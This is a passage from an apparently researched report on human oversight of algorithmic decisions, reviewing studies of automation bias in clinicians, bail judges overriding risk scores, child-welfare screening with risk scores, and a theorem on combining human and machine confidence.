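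After the experiment, only six of the 48 physicians (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale while the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong, which is very poor resolution in Lee and See's terms.

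Half of the physicians had to classify each recording and say how confident they were before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. The researchers expected this to protect them from bad advice, but in the last block this group got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The two groups' results followed significantly different patterns over the four blocks (p = 0.037). But with only 24 physicians in each group, the gap in the last block is less than twice its standard error. The trial is therefore better evidence that judging first does not reliably help than that it does harm, for which the evidence is weak.

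The judge-first group's results also show how physicians came to accept the AI's errors. Their unaided first answers were about equally accurate in all four blocks, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation. From the second block on, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones, which means some physicians abandoned a correct answer. Their confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the stated 96% led physicians to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the AI.

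Such doubt would have been reasonable at first, just as an official should usually defer to a more accurate machine. But a physician who is right 80% of the time alone, and believes the AI is right 96% of the time, should expect to disagree with it on only about 22% of recordings if their errors are unrelated. In the last block, the same physician would disagree with it on about 80% of recordings. With a working AI, that much disagreement would occur in fewer than one in 5,000 blocks. The physician would have to keep count to notice it, and even then could not tell from the count whether the AI, the physician or the quality of the recordings had changed.

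Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study with the opposite result on the order of judgement. People deferred more to an AI if they saw its recommendation first, and the effect was particularly strong when physicians first saw an explanation written by a language model. The heart-sound AI gave only a verdict of normal or abnormal and pictures of the sound, without reasons. A persuasive explanation may be more likely than a one-word verdict to stop people from forming their own view, though neither study compared the two.

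Schlicker and colleagues can't tell how much of the result in the last block came from the AI's errors and how much from the mismatched pictures. The physicians also had no patient to examine and no other tests to consult. A physician on a ward would have more evidence but less time. A real fault might also develop more slowly than one that starts and ends within 40 recordings.

### When results contradict the machine

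Physicians in the heart-sound trial had no correct answers to learn from, but those in the two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) learned the outcome of every case. The 223 participants, recruited online, treated imaginary patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and another 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were useless because both groups of patients responded in the same way.

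In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the drug worked. Patients recovered 70% of the time with it and 20% without it, so the correct rating of its effectiveness was 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. Physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of those labelled "low sensitivity". They rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. Because of the label, about ten fewer of every 30 "low sensitivity" patients were treated, and about five fewer recovered.

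In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. The 118 physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero for both.

Physicians who followed the labels had a harder time disproving them. To find out whether a drug works, a physician has to compare treated patients with untreated ones. But in the second experiment, the average physician treated 23 or 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, saw most of them recover, and had only six or seven untreated patients to compare them with. An official who investigates only the claims a model flags has the same problem, because the official never finds out how many of the other claims were faulty.

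The AI accounts for only part of this. People often believe that a useless treatment works when most patients get better anyway, so the physicians in the second experiment might have overrated the drug even without labels. The effect of the labels is the gap of about 20 points between the two groups. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to a classification may be reasonable when a physician knows nothing about the disease. That is a fair defence of the early decisions, but it applies less well to the ratings physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

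In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor how reliable they thought this AI was had a significant effect on how often they gave the drug. Asking physicians whether they are sceptical about AI may therefore do little to help a department choose vigilant overseers.

### Is the machine special, or is bad advice enough?

None of these physicians received the same wrong labels from a human colleague, so the experiments can't show that people are more gullible about AI than about a colleague. The same question arose over a trial of language-model advice, which Qazi and colleagues reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians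 had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained errors in three cases. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only those three cases, scores on them were about 28 points lower. The advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

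Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that bad information from any source would have this effect. They argued that a wrong laboratory result or a mistaken letter from a specialist would also have lowered the scores, so the trial gives no reason to call the effect automation bias. The design can't rule this out, because Qazi and colleagues compared wrong AI advice with correct AI advice. Their 14-point difference therefore combines the harm of being misled with the loss of good help. The trial would have needed a group of physicians working without advice to isolate the harm, and a group that received the same mistakes from a person to show that people treat a machine's mistakes differently.

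An experiment on mammograms has the same gap but a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review published in 2026, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. Some of each drop must come from losing good advice, but even inexperienced radiologists would surely rate more than one mammogram in five correctly on their own.

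A study that also tested clinicians without AI confirms that wrong advice can be worse than no advice. McKnight's Senior Living reports that the clinicians diagnosed 73.0% of cases correctly on their own. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points.

It is harder to establish whether the source matters, and researchers who have compared sources found a small difference. The Greek teachers described earlier corrected harsh marks a little less when they thought an algorithm had set them, but they corrected a colleague's marks poorly too. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* reports that physicians failed to filter out inaccurate advice. It adds that designers can change an AI, whereas nobody can regulate the advice physicians give one another. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are probably right about most of the effect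 of wrong recommendations.

Their reply fits omission errors less well. The students in the flight simulator received no false information about the events the aid failed to announce. They watched the gauges less closely than students without an aid. A human assistant might have the same effect, but the problem would then come from sharing work, and better information about each case would not solve it.

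The dispute hardly changes how much oversight is worth to an institution. If physicians let half of the wrong recommendations through, patients are no safer just because the physicians would have believed a colleague too. The dispute matters more for deciding how to fix the problem. If people trust machines in particular too much, warnings about AI might help, but if they struggle with wrong advice from any source, the institution has to make the errors easier to see.

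### Large errors can look normal

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found that overseers were less likely to correct a machine's large mistakes than its small ones. Its 292 participants, most of them students in Zurich, predicted how American high-school pupils had ranked in a national maths test. For each of 20 pupils, they saw a recommended prediction and a profile with facts such as family background, favourite subject and career plans. Some participants had to submit the recommendation as it was, while others could change it.

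Participants who could change the recommendation did so 63% of the time, and this made their predictions slightly worse. The average error was 18.0 percentile points when people could adjust and 17.4 when they couldn't (p = 0.04). Sele and Chugunova looked at the quarter of recommendations furthest from the truth, which were wrong by at least 26 points. Participants adjusted 60% of these and 64% of the others. When they did adjust, they changed the worst recommendations by an average of 9.6 points and the others by 11.3.

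The participants saw the same profile as the statistical model. If a pupil's profile suggests an average score but the pupil came near the top, the model will make a large error that nothing in the profile reveals. Similarly, an official reviewing benefits would struggle to spot an error if a claimant's real income appeared in none of the documents, but could notice a rent of £80,000 a week. Overseers can catch large errors only when the information they have shows signs of them.

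The experiment also tested whether people treat a machine's recommendations differently from a person's. Some recommendations came from the model and others from an earlier human participant, but Sele and Chugunova chose them to be within two points of each other, so they differed mainly in their label. People adjusted both equally often. When they did adjust, they moved the human recommendations about 0.9 points further, which is consistent with automation bias but very small compared with the average error of 18 points. People made smaller corrections when the errors were large, whichever source the recommendation came from.

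### Do overseers prevent discrimination?

Lawmakers often want overseers to catch unfair decisions as well as inaccurate ones. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do, in a study for the European Commission with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had performed well.

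About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not change how much people followed the advice. Professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI's advice as the fair AI's. Without AI, they tended to favour women over men. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. They also favoured Germans, and the fair AI did not remove that bias.

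Yet these people often went against the AI. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose the favoured applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by following either AI throughout. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute algorithm aversion to their participants rather than automation bias. Even so, if an AI changes only a few hiring decisions in every hundred, but always against women, women will lose jobs even though each recruiter has good reason to feel independent.

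The professionals' own preferences influenced their decisions just as much with an AI as without one. An overseer who prefers applicants of their own nationality is therefore a poor safeguard against a system with the same preference, and can worsen the decisions of a system without it. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The generic AI predicted performance better than the fair one in the researchers' checks, so a recruiter whose pay depended on performance had a reason to follow it.

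### Following the machine too much or too little

Students in the flight simulator followed the machine too much, and recruiters in the Commission's experiment followed it too little. Part of this difference comes from how often the machine was wrong. People can only err by accepting a machine's answers if it is always wrong, while almost all their possible mistakes are needless overrides if it is nearly always right. An experiment full of planted errors will therefore tend to find over-reliance, and one with an accurate machine will tend to find under-reliance, even if the participants behave in the same way. The physicians who heard the heart sounds made both kinds of mistake within 40 recordings. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that, in research on diagnostic automation, people rely on a machine more as it becomes more reliable, but their reliance falls further short of what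 it should be.

The rest of the difference seems to depend on the task. To check the machine in the simulator, students had to take their eyes off a moving target and read the gauges. The recruiters had no other work to do and saw each applicant's details in a short table, so forming their own opinion took little effort. Time pressure and a second task should make overseers more likely to accept the machine's decisions.

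People who already have a view are also more likely to override the machine. The recruiters had stated their preferences about applicants before they saw any advice, while the physicians treating an invented disease had no opinion of their own to compare with the AI's labels. Similarly, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best. But a prior view protects against the machine's errors only if it is a good one, and some of the recruiters' views came from favoring their compatriots, rather than from years of relevant experience like the radiologists' reading of mammograms.

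Overseers probably also correct a machine more readily when they can make small changes than when they must replace its whole assessment with a different one. Sele and Chugunova's participants could adjust a number up or down, and they did so in most cases. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a system that Catalan prisons use to predict whether inmates will reoffend. Its users can only validate or modify the assessment, and they agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are correct. Some kinds of reoffending that such systems predict are rare, so this agreement may be less careless than it looks, but the paper suggests that offering only these two options encourages users to comply.

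No experiment has varied all of these features together, so predictions based on them are only reasonable guesses. These features suggest that the benefit official will make both kinds of error. With four minutes for each file and one button to accept, the official will probably let through a miscalculated payslip that would take ten minutes to check. The same official may well overrule a correct decision about whether two flatmates are a couple, because they had an opinion on that question before they opened the file.

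## Do experts' overrides improve decisions in practice?

In an experiment, researchers know which of the machine's answers are wrong, but courts and child-protection offices often never find out, partly because of their own decisions. When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody sees whether that defendant would have committed a crime if free. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases have an observed outcome, or "label".

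Which cases are missing depends on the judges' decisions. Suppose a defendant has a low risk score, but the judge reads that he has threatened a witness and jails him. The court's records can't show whether this override was good or needless, because they don't show what he would have done if released. An analyst who looked only at released defendants would leave out every override that sent someone to jail.

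### Comparing judges who get similar cases

If cases are assigned to judges at random, a lenient judge's record can help estimate what a strict judge's jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose Judge A releases all of 1,000 defendants, and 150 of them miss a court date or are arrested again before trial. Judge B releases 800 of 1,000 similar defendants, and 112 of those released (14%) do the same. Judge A's record suggests that about 150 of Judge B's defendants would have done so if all 1,000 had been released. Subtracting the 112 leaves about 38 of the 200 who were jailed.

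We can also use Judge A's record to work out how Judge B would have done by following the risk score. Suppose 96 of Judge A's 800 lowest-scoring defendants caused trouble. A rule that released the 800 lowest-scoring defendants would then have a misconduct rate of 12%. Judge B released the same number with a rate of 14%, so Judge B's departures from the score made the decisions worse.

The comparison is fair only because both release 800 people. A judge who releases only the 300 safest-looking defendants will see little misconduct, even if the judge is no better than the score at predicting it. Comparing them at the same release rate separates skill from strictness, much as signal detection theory separates sensitivity from the criterion.

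Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, applied this reasoning to 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Judges received a simple points-based score with a recommendation to release or detain, which they could override for any reason. The rota assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift. The law required judges to release most defendants while keeping down missed court dates and new arrests, which the researchers count together as misconduct.

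Because no judge released everyone, Angelova and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against that judge's release rate. They extended the trend to a release rate of 100%, which gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants. They repeated this for the defendants below each risk-score cutoff to estimate how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had released defendants by score alone, at each judge's own release rate.

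### Most bail judges did worse than the score

The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. About 90% of judges had more misconduct than following the score would have produced at the same release rate. On average, their overrides added 2.4 percentage points to the misconduct rate. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, though this figure has a wide margin of error.

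The estimates also give a rough idea of how risky the jailed defendants were. For every 1,000 defendants, the judges released 830, and about 132 of those (15.9%) committed misconduct. If the court had released all 1,000, about 147 (14.7%) would have. By this estimate, only about 15 of the 170 people jailed, or 9%, would have committed misconduct, a lower rate than among those released. The 14.7% is uncertain enough that the true share of jailed defendants who would have committed misconduct could be anything from almost none to about one in five. Even one in five would be only slightly above the rate among released defendants.

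These results depend on extending a trend line past the data, but usually not far, because many judges already released nearly all low-scoring defendants. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and put bounds on the rest, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the score. A more sophisticated machine-learning model would have done better than about 95% of the judges.

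The other 10% of judges did better than the score, and this was not just luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and used the earlier half to predict misconduct in the later one. When the predicted misconduct rate was one point higher for one judge than for another, the actual rate was about 0.7 points higher on average.

### What the better judges did differently

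To look for the source of the difference, the researchers split the judges into a more skilled and a less skilled group. A judge counted as more skilled if the chance that they were worse than the score was below 90%, so some judges in that group probably add errors too.

The more skilled judges overrode the score about as often as the others and had similar experience, politics and legal training. Judges with a past career in law enforcement were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the more skilled group. This was the only characteristic that predicted skill, and with 62 judges and several characteristics tested, it could easily be a coincidence.

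Both groups treated the facts that go into the score, such as prior arrests, in almost the same way, but they differed in how they used everything else. The judges usually decided from a written report, before a video hearing that generally lasted less than five minutes. The report included information left out of the score, such as whether the defendant was homeless, lived in another state, showed signs of mental illness or seemed to threaten a victim.

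Angelova and colleagues modeled each group's decisions from only the facts used in the score. The less skilled judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, as Goldberg's clinicians had half a century earlier. The more skilled judges did better than their model, which suggests that they got useful information from the rest of the report.

The less skilled judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted much. They gave too little weight to warning signs that did predict misconduct, such as a threat to a victim. After a defendant out on release was accused of a serious violent crime, the less skilled judges' release rates for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the more skilled judges' rates hardly changed. In a survey, the less skilled judges gave far more importance to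 demographic factors such as race, and the more skilled ones to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay.

Whether people override a recommendation also depends on how the decision will look to others. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then went back to normal. Their greater compliance barely changed misconduct. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge expects from a decision. For example, a judge who releases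 someone on official advice may expect less blame if the release goes badly.

### Sentencing and hiring

The selective labels problem also arises in sentencing, because someone in prison can't reoffend outside it. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied risk scores for people convicted of felonies in Virginia. In part of the study, they compared defendants whose scores fell just above or just below a cutoff, who should be alike in most other ways.

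The scores influenced the judges, who gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower ones. But this did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. In an earlier version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. They attributed at least part of the disappointing result to the judges' discretion. The judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests that they were pursuing their own aims and not just making random mistakes.

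Employers never learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed, so researchers compare managers who had similar applicants. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) did this at 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test increased how long new employees stayed by about 15%. But managers who frequently overruled it made worse hires than managers who mostly followed it. If these managers had known something useful about the applicants that the test missed, their hires should have been better.

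Among the bail judges, the number of overrides was not a reliable indicator of skill, so a personnel department that counts overrides to spot poor judgement might be misled.

### Child protection: a randomised trial

The best evidence in favour of human discretion comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They have only minutes for each report and can investigate only about 30% of them. The trial covered 4,681 children and randomised whether teams could see a family's risk score, which ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the agency would remove a child from home within two years. When the score was available, teams recorded looking at it in at least 73% of cases.

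Grimon and Mills measured the results with statewide hospital records. This eases the selective labels problem, because an injured child appears in the records whether or not anybody investigated the family. When teams could see the score, hospital admissions involving injury fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). They had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. Both results are encouraging, but the statistical evidence is not overwhelming.

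The teams achieved this by choosing better among families with similar scores, not by following the score. They investigated no more families than before, and no more of the high-scoring ones. Investigators found injuries on about 6% of the children they visited when the team had no score, and on about 11% when it had one.

The score came almost entirely from the family's past and left out the new report, but the social workers knew what the caller had said. A child with no history could have a low score even if the caller described sexual abuse, which the law required the agency to investigate. Another child could have a very high score because of old cases, even if the new report described nothing that counted as abuse. The score saved the teams some of the work of piecing together the history. Their notes suggest that they spent more of the discussion on custody, siblings and recent changes.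 Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases.

Social workers made every decision in both groups, so the trial shows that they do better with a score than without one. It did not test them against the algorithm alone. The bail study compared judges who had a score with the score alone. Both results could hold in the same office if a score improves people's decisions but following it strictly would improve them further.

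The law did not allow the score to decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if it had. They considered a rule under which the county would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores, and made assumptions that favoured the rule. For instance, they assumed that no child would have been worse off without a visit that social workers had made but the rule would have cancelled. Even so, the teams with the score did slightly better than the rule, though the difference was well within the margin of error. The estimate gives no sign that the county should have let the score decide, but it doesn't prove that people using the score make better decisions than the score alone.

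### When a fault made the scores wrong

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a similar score in August 2016, and for more than a year a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The system often counted no past contacts with public services for families that had some. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and checked whether staff had followed the wrong ones. Researchers could not ethically plant such errors in real cases of suspected child abuse, so the fault offered a rare test.

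Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, and to only 15% of the others. So the extra investigations seem to have gone to families who needed them.

Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. The county labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory" investigations, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. They investigated 66% of the cases with this label and 57% of those labelled only because of the fault, so they overrode 43% of the wrong labels and a little under 34% of the right ones. That corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.3, compared with about 0.8 for scores that were too low. "Wrong" here means only that the computer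 had miscalculated the score, and a correctly calculated score can still be a poor guide to a particular child's risk.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to other information made the difference. Staff heard the call, which was not used in the score. They could also open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct even when it was missing from the score's inputs. An overseer who saw only the score and its inputs would have lacked the same history.

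The staff may not have noticed that any score was wrong. If they mostly decided from the call and the records, as they had before 2016, their decisions would still match the corrected scores better than the faulty ones. The children benefited either way, but the reason affects how long the protection lasts, because these staff had learned to decide without a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2022 study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that newer workers' decisions stayed closer to the score than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool arrived. The study does not show that the newer workers were worse, but an office whose staff have all trained with the score may catch fewer faults.

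### Racial disparities

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened in Allegheny County if decisions had depended on the algorithm's score alone. They compared staff's decisions with a hypothetical rule that investigated every child with a score of 15 or more, and interviewed 13 of the staff. After the county sent them better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) redid the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

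| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the score | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The imagined rule would also have led to investigations of more children overall, about 58% compared with 47%, which could explain some of the larger gap but not all of it. A much stricter rule limiting investigations to the "mandatory" cases, about 26% of children, would still have had a gap of 11.7 points.

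Staff kept the gap small mainly by continuing to investigate Black and white children at about the same rates as before. Cheng and colleagues found that staff looked at each case as a whole and corrected for what they saw as the score's limits. Sometimes this meant ignoring facts that went into the score. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, and who thought a prison term from ten years earlier was no longer relevant. If Black parents are more likely to have old criminal records, ignoring those records will narrow the gap even if the worker never thinks about race.

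A smaller gap may not be fairer, since more children in one group may need help. The data also can't settle whether the staff's decisions were more accurate than the score alone. In the original analysis, the score was more accurate, by 51.0% to 46.5%, but with the corrected data the staff were, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the figures support a conclusion either way.

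### An error, or a different goal?

They also doubt that accuracy was the right test. The score predicts whether someone will report the child again or whether the agency will remove the child from home, but staff were deciding whether a family needed a visit now. An override can be a good decision about a visit even if it looks like a mistake when judged by those later outcomes.

In Virginia, for example, judges tended to be lenient with young defendants, even though young people are more likely to reoffend and their risk scores reflected this. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence may know the risk but think the young are less to blame. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. A researcher who counts only new offences will record the short sentence as a bad override.

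The highest-risk cases are also not always the ones where intervention helps most. Within the previous year, the agency in the Colorado trial had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score. Another visit to one of those families might achieve little, while a first visit to a lower-scoring family could stop harm early. Grimon and Mills think the social workers were partly judging where a visit would help, which the score was not designed to predict.

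This defence is much weaker for the bail judges, because the law gave them a single aim. Angelova and colleagues still tested whether other aims might explain the judges' decisions. To allow for judges who tolerated missed court dates in order to prevent violence, they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and about 91% of judges still did worse than the score. Judges who beat the score on accuracy also tended to beat it on racial fairness, so most of the others were not giving up accuracy for fairness.

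An institution that lets overseers justify any override by appealing to a higher goal will never find a bad one. It can instead ask overseers to state their goal when they override the machine, and then check whether they apply it consistently. A judge who believes in leniency for the young should show it to young defendants of every race, both before and after a shocking crime. The less skilled bail judges would fail that test. If the goal is legitimate and overseers apply it consistently, the institution should include that goal when it scores their decisions.

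### Trust in a particular person, on a particular kind of case

The average bail judge made decisions worse by overriding the score, but judges differed widely. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the less skilled group raised the misconduct rate 3.5 percentage points above what the score alone would have produced, while the more skilled group lowered it by 1.5 points. A court would lose the good overrides if it banned them all and keep many more bad ones if it trusted all its judges equally, and neither policy would use what the court could know about its own judges.

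Lee and See's idea of specificity, that trust should match each function of a machine separately, therefore also applies to overseers. The staff in Allegheny County deserved more trust when they judged a score too low than when they judged it too high.

Experience did not predict which bail judges were good, so job titles and years of service are poor substitutes for a record. But one person's record depends a lot on luck. Bail judges averaged about 600 cases each, and Angelova and colleagues still could not reliably estimate how good any one judge was. They therefore used a method called shrinkage, which moves each judge's result towards the average for all judges, and moves it furthest where there is least evidence.

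Suppose that 40% of overrides in a benefits office turn out to be right, and that officials' true rates typically differ from this average by about nine percentage points. One official was right in 14 of 20 overrides, or 70%. With so few cases, the official's own record should get about 40% of the weight and the office average about 60%, which gives an estimate of 52%. That is barely above the 50% needed for overrides to reduce errors. If the official had been right in 140 of 200 overrides, the estimate would be about 66%, and the department could rely on it much more confidently.

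Dividing the record by kind of case leaves less evidence about each kind, so the results are less certain. A department will probably have to start with two or three broad kinds and trust most officials about equally until it has more evidence. Assigning files at random within each kind would make that evidence more useful. If the department gives the hardest files to its best officials, their results will look worse than they are, and it won't be able to compare officials the way the bail judges were compared.

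## If human and machine both know how sure to be, do they decide better together?

A department could train an official until their stated confidence was calibrated, and buy a benefit system whose probabilities were calibrated too. Whenever either gave an answer with 80% confidence, it would be right 80% of the time. Even so, letting whichever was more confident decide each claim can produce more wrong decisions than either would make alone.

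In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study fixed rules that answer yes-or-no questions by combining the parties' calibrated probabilities, for instance by averaging them or following the more confident party. They prove that unless such a rule in effect always follows the same party, it is less accurate than every party on some possible sets of cases, including when the parties are one person and one machine.

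### Thirty claims

An invented set of 30 claims shows how this can happen. For each claim, the official and the system separately estimate the probability that the claimant is entitled to payment. Each answers "yes" if their own estimate is above 50% and "no" if it is below.

| Number of claims | Claimants entitled | The official says | The system says |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 90% | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | 90% | 40% |
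| 9 | 9 | 60% | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 40% | 90% |
| 6 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 2 | 40% | 40% |

The official is calibrated. They give ten claimants a 90% chance of being entitled, and nine of them are. They give 15 a 60% chance, and nine are. They give five a 40% chance, and two are. By approving the first two groups and rejecting the third, the official gets 9 + 9 + 3 = 21 of the 30 claims right. The system's record mirrors the official's, so it is also calibrated and right 21 times.

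| Rule | Right answers out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Always follow the official, or always follow the system | 21 |
| Follow whichever is more confident | 20 |
| Average the two probabilities | 20 |
| Follow whichever is less confident | 22 |
| Answer "no" whenever they disagree | 22 |
| Give the best answer for each combination of probabilities | 28 |

The official and the system give different answers on only two claims, and both times the one that gives 90% is wrong. Each alone gets one of these claims right, but following the more confident one gets both wrong. The official's 90% is right nine times in ten overall, but never when the system gives 40%. Calibration averages over every answer the other party might give, so a probability can be calibrated on its own and still be badly wrong once the other party's answer is known.

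Answering "no" whenever the official and the system disagree does better than either alone, but the department couldn't find this rule from their separate records. It needs a joint record of what both said about the same claims and what turned out to be true. A joint record would also show that nobody is entitled when both say 60%, which accounts for most of the improvement to 28. With real claims, the department would need many more than 30, because the rule about disagreements is based on only two.

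### Why no rule is safe

Peng and colleagues prove the theorem by building, for any given rule, a set of cases that defeats it. Suppose the rule answers "yes" when the official gives a 90% chance of "yes" and the system gives 40%, so it goes against the system. Suppose also that they give these probabilities for three claims, and the right answer to all three is "no".

The official would no longer be calibrated if these were the only claims they rated at 90%. We can therefore add 27 claims where the right answer is "yes", which look to the official like the original three but which the system recognises with certainty. We can also add two "yes" claims that look to the system like the original three but which the official recognises with certainty. Both are then calibrated, because the right answer is "yes" for 27 of the official's 30 claims at 90% and for two of the system's five at 40%.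 The rule gets at most 29 of the 32 claims right, while the official alone gets 29 and the system alone gets 30.

If the rule also goes against the official in some cases, the same method gives another set of claims on which the rule does worse than the official and no better than the system. When the two sets are combined in suitable proportions, the rule does worse than both the official and the system. For the rule of following the more confident party, the combined set has 64 claims. The official and the system each get 59 right, and the rule gets 58 right.

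The theorem rules out a guarantee only for the number of right answers, and it doesn't imply that such rules will usually fail. If the department wants a probability rather than a decision, averaging the two parties' probabilities never gives a worse squared error than that of the less accurate party. On the 30 claims, averaging improves the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.17, even though it gets one more claim wrong.

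Complete certainty is an exception, because a calibrated official who is 100% sure is always right, whatever the system says. Peng and colleagues suggest letting one party decide every case while the other corrects only obvious errors. An official might step in only for errors such as a weekly rent of £80,000 or a payment to someone who has died. Being 95% sure is not enough, because the system's answer may differ from the official's in exactly the cases where the official is wrong. A finite record also can't prove that an official's certainty is justified. An official who was right in all of 50 "certain" overrides could still be wrong about 6% of the time.

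Independent errors would also help. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows that a majority vote is more accurate than any one juror if the jurors are each more often right than wrong and err independently. With independent errors, three officials who are each right 80% of the time would reach the right majority decision about 90% of the time. But a department can't assume independence when the official and the system read the same blurred payslip, so it has to find out how their errors overlap.

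### Do people and machines do better together in practice?

Real overseers have a harder job than the theorem assumes, because their confidence is often badly calibrated and they combine it with the machine's intuitively. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium.

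On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same design for several tasks. When classifying bird pictures, people got 81% right, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI again 73% and the pair 69%.

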